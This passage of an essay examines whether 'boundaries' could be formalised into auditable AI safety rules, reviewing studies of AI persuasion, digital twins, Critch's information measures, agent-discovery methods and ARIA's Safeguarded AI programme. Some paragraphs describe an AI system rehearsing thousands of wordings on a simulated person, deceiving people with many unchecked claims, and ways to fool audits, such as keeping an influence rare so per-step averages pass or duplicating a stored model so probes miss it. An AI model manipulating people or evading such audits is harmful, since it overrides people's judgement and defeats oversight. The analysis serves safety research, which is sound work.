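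These users had all linked publicly to their LinkedIn pages, which Lermen and colleagues used to check the agent's answers. They acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. They also ran the agent on partially redacted interviews with 33 scientists, and judged that it had correctly identified nine. This rate was lower, but the scientists had not publicly identified themselves.

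### Predicting one person and predicting the average

Suppose 70 per cent of a hospital's nurses would accept a certain contract. A simulator that labels a random 70 per cent of them "accept" gets the average right, but on average it is right for only 58 per cent of the nurses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A simulator that predicts "accept" for everyone is right for 70 per cent of the nurses, but doesn't distinguish between them. An election campaign might need only the average, but an employer who wants to find the lowest salary that one nurse will take has to know how she differs from the rest.

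The best-known attempt to simulate individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person would. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own. Simulations given only demographic facts reached about 71 per cent, so much of the agreement didn't depend on the interviews.

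Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) compared members of a national American panel with twins built from extensive data about each member. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2. The personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the group's average. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

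The two results can both be true because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, a simulation can achieve high accuracy by giving that answer too. Correlation measures only how well the simulation predicts differences between people, which someone would need to know to treat one person differently from another. The studies also asked different questions, and a long interview about someone's life may reveal more about their social attitudes than about their behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment.

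The useful prediction for influencing someone is which message will persuade them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) built a system to predict this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*. One trained component searches a person's past activity for relevant records, and another condenses them into a profile. A predictor then uses the profile to estimate how persuasive a message would be to that person. They found that effective profiles depended on the context and the predictor rather than on fixed attributes. Correctly guessing someone's age, sex and politics may therefore do little to help persuade them.

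Weak prediction also makes rehearsal less dangerous. A system that tried 10,000 wordings on a poor simulation of Nadia would tend to choose one that worked because of the simulation's errors, and the real Nadia might not respond to it. The danger would grow if the simulations improved, or if the system could correct them by watching how she reacted.

### What personal information adds to persuasion

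A persuader gains from knowing people only if different messages work on different people. The most that perfect knowledge could add is

Gain = Average over people of (effect of the best message for that person) − Largest average effect of any single message

Suppose a persuader can send each person one of two messages. The first moves half the audience 12 points towards the persuader's position and the other half 4 points, and the second does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message would move them 8 points on average, while always choosing the better message for each person would move them 12. If the persuader chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the average would be 8.8, so most of the possible gain would be lost. If the first message worked better on everyone, even a perfect model of each person would not improve on sending that message to the whole audience.

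The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a persuader who can personalize has strictly more options than one who can't, so it suggests asking which method of personalizing works best, and by how much, rather than whether any could help. But tailoring a message wrongly can lose the persuader more than tailoring it correctly would have gained. In the donation appeals tested by *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages tailored to the wrong kind of recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first.

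Earlier results were also mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across four studies with 1,788 participants in total that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they agreed that this result wasn't conclusive because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

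*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that personalization makes arguments more persuasive. In the study, 900 participants were assigned to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

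When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. This comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds personal data. Without the data, the odds with GPT-4 were 21.9 per cent higher than the same human baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the odds were 48.7 per cent higher when GPT-4 had the data than when it did not.

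The original paper reported that difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew the claim in September 2026 (*Author Correction*) because of a calculation error. The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.9 per cent to +127.6 per cent, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Human debaters' odds were 15.7 per cent lower with the same facts than without them, but that difference wasn't significant either.

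The 81.2 per cent figure is still cited as the effect of personal data alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the advantage over a persuader without such data. In that paper's experiment, every persuasive model had the participant's profile, so comparing the models couldn't show what the profile contributed.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To isolate the effect of personal information, the researchers randomly varied whether the model used it. In the simplest form of personalization, the model saw the participant's initial rating and their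 written explanation of it. Other forms used personal data, including age, gender, education, ideology and party, to train the models or to choose their replies.

Averaged over all the versions, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect was real but small, and never exceeded 1 point for any method in any of the three experiments. Several other changes made more difference:

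| What the researchers changed | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model used personal information | 0.43 |
| The prompt told the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| A second model selected the most persuasive reply, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| The model held a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o replaced an older one | 3.50 |

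The reply-selecting model is a real but modest form of rehearsal. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. This helped the open-source models considerably, but the average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. Giving the selector the person's demographic and political details added less than 1 point. The selector seems to have learned mainly what persuades people in general.

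However, participants could still reveal a good deal about themselves to the models that weren't given personal information, since the conversations lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of extra information on top of that, not the difference between knowing someone and knowing nothing about them.

### Out-persuading people without studying them

General skill at persuasion can give an AI considerable influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. None of the comparisons varied how much the AI knew about the person it was talking to.

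On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people 8.2 percentage points further than the volunteers did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. After the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, it still had a 4.1-point advantage. The debaters wrote 54-word replies in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.

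The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted persuasive effect, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at recognizing inaccurate claims, so an AI that makes many claims could deceive people on a large scale without having studied any of them first.

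One possible reason more claims help is that people are more likely to encounter the argument they find most convincing, though Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't confirm this. If so, making more claims substitutes for knowing about the person. In the example with two messages, a persuader who can send both doesn't need to know which one will work. A human canvasser with time for only a few points has to choose, and would benefit more from a good model of the listener.

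The AI's advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. A similar advantage across many kinds of people fits the small effect of personalization in the earlier experiments, though it doesn't prove that the same message suits them all. In an experiment on charitable giving, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 per cent.

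Most of the change in attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

A ban on modelling individuals would therefore leave intact most of the persuasive power measured so far. The experiments also give little support to the fear that an AI system can control what someone thinks by knowing a few facts about them. But they don't show that a model of a person is useless until it is perfect, because persuading someone in a short conversation is only one of its uses.

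### Influence that these experiments do not measure

An average effect can be small even if a few people are very easy to influence. An average gain of 0.43 points could come from a gain of 43 points for one person in a hundred and none for anyone else. There is no evidence of a pattern this extreme, but a safety rule that, like davidad's, protects the worst-off citizen would have to allow for it.

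The participants also talked to a stranger about politics, usually only briefly. An assistant that has worked with someone for years might know their fears and habits, and could keep revising its model of them after each attempt at influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with chatbots, some of them personalized through a survey or memory. Compared with a control group, neither form of personalization increased people's regret about sharing information or about their decisions during the study, or changed how appropriate or competent they found the chatbot. These ratings may not reveal influence, because a person who had been influenced without noticing might give the same ones.

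Power over someone doesn't require persuasion, either. The hospital's system could pay Nadia less without changing her mind, but it had to predict how little she would accept, and digital twins have done poorly at predicting individuals. If the simulation put her limit too low, she would refuse the offer, and if it put the limit too high, the hospital would save less than it could have. Other forms of pressure require only a fact. Someone who works out that a colleague is hiding a pregnancy or their sexual orientation can threaten to reveal it, even if they are bad at arguing. For this kind of pressure, the strong results on inferring traits and identities matter most, and experiments on attitude change provide almost no evidence.

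For a republican, such results help show how much power a model adds. They can't settle whether making the model is wrong in itself, because neither Mainz's argument nor Rumbold and Wilson's depends on how much influence an inference gives.

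## Which definition an AI system could be held to

Enforcing one of these definitions would require a way to tell whether an AI system had complied. Critch's formulas give a number of bits, which a rule could limit, but the number depends on which histories of the world someone chooses to include in the calculation.

### A glider in an empty world

In August 2024, a critic on LessWrong explained why they had given up on their plan to build on Critch's measures. Their example comes from Lenia, an artificial-life program in which smooth patterns form and move on a grid. Some, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel. A robust glider seems to have a boundary, and the critic traced this impression to imagining what might happen to it, such as bullets flying at it, and expecting it to stay mostly intact.

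Critch's measures average over a probability distribution of complete world histories. Suppose the distribution contains only histories in which a single glider crosses an empty world, in a random direction from a random starting point. Lenia's rules involve no chance, so anyone who sees a large enough piece of the glider can work out where the rest is and where it will go. The rest of the world adds nothing to the prediction, so infiltration is 0. Infiltration would also be 0 for a fragile glider that the first bullet would destroy, and for a boundary drawn through the middle of a glider. The critic calls this "accidental boundary-ness".

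If the distribution also includes histories with bullets and rival patterns, the fragile glider and the misplaced boundary should do worse. Critch's measure is then causal in a trivial sense, because the distribution already includes the results of natural experiments. But someone had to decide to include the bullets, and how much weight to give histories whose starting conditions are so finely tuned that everything decays into noise. The critic thinks these histories should get little weight, but admits that this feels subjective.

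A developer could use the same freedom to pass an audit. Suppose an AI system sometimes switches on the juror's coil, which then sets her leaning by a coin toss, and otherwise leaves her alone. Infiltration is 0.81 bits per step if the coil is on half the time, 0.045 bits if it is on at one step in a hundred, and 0.006 bits at one step in a thousand. Under a limit of 0.01 bits, the developer would only have to argue that the coil is rarely on, even though it has the same effect on her each time. Taking the maximum over time steps would not help, because the figure for each step is already an average over histories.

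The critic concluded that the distribution has to come from the stable mechanisms of the world. If Lenia contains a gun that shoots in random directions, histories with bullets are realistic, but no mechanism sets up the conditions that turn everything into noise. A better approach would start with a causal model of these mechanisms and test the boundary by intervening. The model would also show which interventions are worth trying. When someone asked whether mutual information and causality are connected, the critic guessed that informational and causal separation need separate measures. Janzing's formula connects conditional mutual information to the strength of a causal arrow, but the term by which they differ can be large, so the guess seems right.

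The argument works well for gliders but needs a change before it can protect people. Finely tuned conditions are unrealistic in Lenia because nothing there is trying to bring them about. An AI system that rehearsed 10,000 wordings on a simulation of Nadia would be searching for the rare conditions in which her judgement fails. A safety rule therefore has to cover what the system is able to do, even if nothing does it yet.

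### Finding a boundary by experiment

The critic proposed starting from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which uses experiments to identify agents in a causal diagram. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the flow as well as anything designed to, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

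The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left instead. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four.

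The diagram therefore needs two kinds of variables. Ordinary variables describe a single occasion: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and how the mouse chooses. The experimenter changes one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and sees what responds. How the mouse chooses responds both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese tends to be.

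The experimenter then cuts links in the diagram to find out why. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cares about position only as a means. It wants the cheese regardless of any further effect. If its choice has no effects, it stops adapting to anything. The choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is the mouse's goal.

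This locates part of a boundary. A person's decisions roughly correspond to the active boundary, and the information they depend on to the passive one. But the method doesn't determine which of the other variables are inside the person, and it sometimes puts the edge of an agent in a surprising place. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that people usually count as agents because they adapt when informed. Someone with severe dementia might not adapt, but would need protection at least as much as anyone else.

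Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Someone also has to choose the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent if the diagram includes mechanism variables but not if it omits them, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same causal model. The paper proposes a continuous measure that works in ordinary causal models.

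The procedure also requires many experiments. With six two-valued variables, its simplest version may need 480 comparisons, and with twenty, nearly 100 million, though more efficient versions exist. Each change to a mechanism must also last until the agent has finished learning about it. This is feasible in a software simulation, where Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful. They support it with proofs and worked examples. To apply it to Nadia, an auditor would have to keep rearranging her life to see how she reacted, which would be worse than most of the violations the audit was meant to find.

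### Finding a boundary by watching

Other methods work from records alone. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts with measurements of two interacting things, such as a driver and a set of traffic lights. If the driver moves on green and stops otherwise, red and amber lead to the same prediction about what she does next, so an observer can treat them as one signal. Grouping the lights' possible histories in this way leaves only the differences that matter to the driver, which are her sensory variables. Grouping the driver's histories by their effect on the lights gives her active variables. The two sets together form the causal blanket.

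A causal blanket handles memory better than an ordinary Markov blanket because it connects the past with the next step. It allows for someone who remembers where she parked but can't see the car.

However, someone must first decide which measurements belong to the driver and which to the lights. Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, so a division that split the driver in half would have one too. They suggest preferring divisions in which the next states of the two parts are independent once their pasts are known. Their blankets support conclusions about interventions only if the scientist has observed the whole system, which nobody can do with a person. The blankets capture influence as transfer entropy, so they would miss the mirror case. The paper is theoretical and does not test the blankets on a real system.

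*Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, tries to do without the initial division. Its program takes unlabelled measurements, discards variables that hardly change, and groups the rest by mutual information. It then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak. If a test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal.

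So far the program has only run on simulated agents that follow very simple rules, and even there it made mistakes. It quickly merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also treated separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. According to the post, an unobserved common cause could mislead it too. The program might well merge an AI assistant with someone who relies on it all day, and then there would be no boundary between them for a rule to protect.

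Some methods need even more information. The working draft *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) starts from the probability of moving from each state of a system to every other. For twenty yes-or-no variables, this requires a table of about a trillion entries.

All these methods also need variables that stay with a person who moves. Demski objected that a blanket in a fixed diagram can't do this. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop either way. Any blanket drawn for it will contain empty air or leave out some of the grasshopper. Demski withdrew the objection after Wentworth replied that any variable that makes inside and outside independent can serve as a blanket, even if it doesn't correspond neatly to a causal diagram.

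An auditor who wants to run experiments needs to connect the variables to a causal diagram, because otherwise it is unclear what changing one would involve. A commenter on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* suggested linking a detailed causal diagram to a simpler one, so that every intervention on the simple diagram matches one on the detailed diagram. This would probably work if someone could construct the link, but constructing it for a person requires already knowing a good deal about where the person is.

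### What an auditor could check

To calculate infiltration or exfiltration, an auditor would need a record of the person's thoughts, so checking for a violation would itself require reading her mind. A rule against correlation has the same problem, because it compares the AI system's state with hers. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* acknowledges that "for sure we can't look into humans", but notes that auditors might have access to the insides of a powerful AI system.

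Even with a complete record, independent variables look slightly dependent by chance in a limited sample. Suppose an auditor estimates the conditional mutual information between two yes-or-no variables, holding ten other yes-or-no facts fixed. If the true value is 0, the estimate from 100,000 observations will average about 0.007 bits, by a standard approximation. With twenty facts, the auditor would need about 100 million observations to get the same average error. Statisticians can correct for some of this error, but a serious leak could still be hard to tell from noise, because a scanner that identified everyone with a one-in-a-thousand disease would extract only 0.011 bits per person.

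An auditor can more realistically check what the AI system does, what data it can reach, and what its model contains.

For a check on effects, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the general arrangement: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, gives an example of such a specification, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing:

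P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ δ

"Boundary violation" could replace "harm" if somebody defined it. Testing alone can't establish that the rate of harm, δ, is very small. After 3,000 trials without harm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand, and getting to one in a million would take three million clean trials. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) pointed out that tests also provide little assurance about untested conditions. He wanted proofs that covered an infinite family of conditions.

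Doing nothing is sometimes a poor baseline. If the hospital's rostering system did nothing, there would be no rota and the wards would close, so almost any rota would look harmless by comparison, even one that made nurses work while ill. The hospital should instead compare the system with the person who used to write the rota. But if the rule lets the developer choose the baseline, they can pick one that makes the system look good.

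Access to data is much easier to audit. An auditor can read the system's permissions before it runs and its logs afterwards, and doesn't need a theory of what a person is. Whether or not Lakin is right to doubt that anyone else can prevent exfiltration, a hospital can prevent its own software from connecting to a scanner. But this audit would miss what a system infers from data it is allowed to use. Nadia's hospital could pass and still learn that she was pregnant, because it had good reason to keep each record it used.

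An auditor could check a model's contents by training a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict pregnancy from the system's internal states. But a probe might also predict pregnancy from the raw records of coffee and shift swaps, so its success would not show that the system had drawn the inference. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes, but does not implement, measuring how much a piece of one agent's memory helps predict another agent's action, given the rest of the first agent's state. This measure could miss the system's model of Nadia if it were stored twice, because neither copy would improve a prediction that already used the other, and a developer could use such duplication to hide a model.

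A better test is to change the AI system's input and see whether its behaviour changes. An auditor could run the system on Nadia's real file and on a copy without the three signs of pregnancy, then compare the salaries it offers. Removing only the refusal of X-ray work would not be enough, because the other two signs would still put the chance of pregnancy at 45 per cent. Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, and Nadia doesn't have to undergo anything because the auditor runs it on the system. However, it detects only how the system uses a model in the situations tested, and would miss a model stored for later use.

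### Whom each rule would wrongly block

Every rule would also prohibit things that people need:

| Rule for the AI system | A use it would wrongly block | A harm it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| No influence that bypasses the senses | A defibrillator that restarts an unconscious stranger's heart | False readings, threats and rehearsed persuasion |
| No influence by any route | A warning that a building is on fire | A covert scan |
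| No information except what people choose to express | A monitor that tracks a premature baby's oxygen level | Inferences from what they openly do |
| No models of individuals | Speech recognition adapted to someone whose speech others can't understand | Persuasion that works on almost everybody |
| No correlation with anyone's inner states | Nearly all useful assistance, since it has to match what the user needs | The same harm done to everyone |

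Exceptions for consent would allow some of these uses, but the unconscious stranger and the premature baby, who need them most, cannot consent. Someone else would have to consent for them, and the auditor would have to check that this person was entitled to do so. Applying the rule, which seemed to require only measurements, would then also require something like guardianship law.

Some of these errors are also easier to discover than others. Doctors will notice and complain if a rule blocks a defibrillator, but a person scanned covertly may never find out that the rule allowed it. Strict limits on access are easy to check, and their mistakes are also mostly visible, so a regulator can correct them, though too late for anyone who needed the defibrillator before then.

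The last row is the strangest. A rule against correlation would permit an AI system to give everyone on Earth the same poison, because the system could do this without any information about them, so its state would not have to vary with theirs. The same rule would forbid it from working out which antidote each person needed.

### What became of the idea

Researchers tried to develop the mathematics of boundaries at two workshops in 2024. The first, in February, was mostly about concepts. Its thirteen participants included Critch, Garrabrant, davidad and Demski, according to an issue of Lakin's newsletter also titled *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* The blogger Scott Alexander granted $40,000 for boundaries projects and workshops.

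The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in April. The organizers invited more mathematicians, hoping for a model that took a position on the open questions and was specific enough to be useful. davidad had hoped to come but couldn't. On the second of the four days, the group found a talk on control theory, the study of how to keep a system in a desired state despite disturbances, so engaging that they agreed to spend the remaining time on related ideas. Other sessions covered gliders and the law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs responses as varied as the disturbances it has to counter.

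One organizer afterward wanted separate words for two things that people had been calling boundaries. A "membrane" would separate an agent's body from its surroundings, and a "viability regime" would be the range of conditions in which the agent can live. The distinction explains davidad's odd verdict on food. Starvation takes a person out of their viability regime but leaves their membrane intact, so a rule that protects only membranes permits it.

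The workshop produced several write-ups, including the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), but afterward the organizers were still looking for funding to work on the open problems. One organizer thought that a proposed next step, translating boundary violations between different scientific models, might move far from Critch's original formulation. The newest post in Lakin's sequence on the subject, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, is about two years old.

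ARIA's programme continues with a different aim. The original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, and ARIA hoped for an international consensus on using it. The thesis of May 2026 describes a timely consensus as less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools with which AI systems can write software and prove it correct, and £18 million originally intended for training specialised models now funds that work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the total budget as £59 million and lists davidad as technical advisor. Cybersecurity is the first application, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

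The 2026 thesis does not use boundaries in Critch's sense. The closest thing to them is a computer firewall, one of Critch's examples. In November 2025, davidad told ARIA that a formally verified firewall was his leading candidate for a first demonstration. Verification has worked well for similar software. Ammann cites an American research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But engineers decide what may pass through a firewall and can list it exactly, and nobody has written such a list for a person.

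A specification also needs to reflect what people will accept, and the thesis treats this as an open problem. It calls for research on how to elicit the preferences of the people a specification affects and how to combine those preferences when they conflict. Critch and davidad had been interested in boundaries partly because they hoped a boundary-based rule could protect people before anyone had solved that problem.
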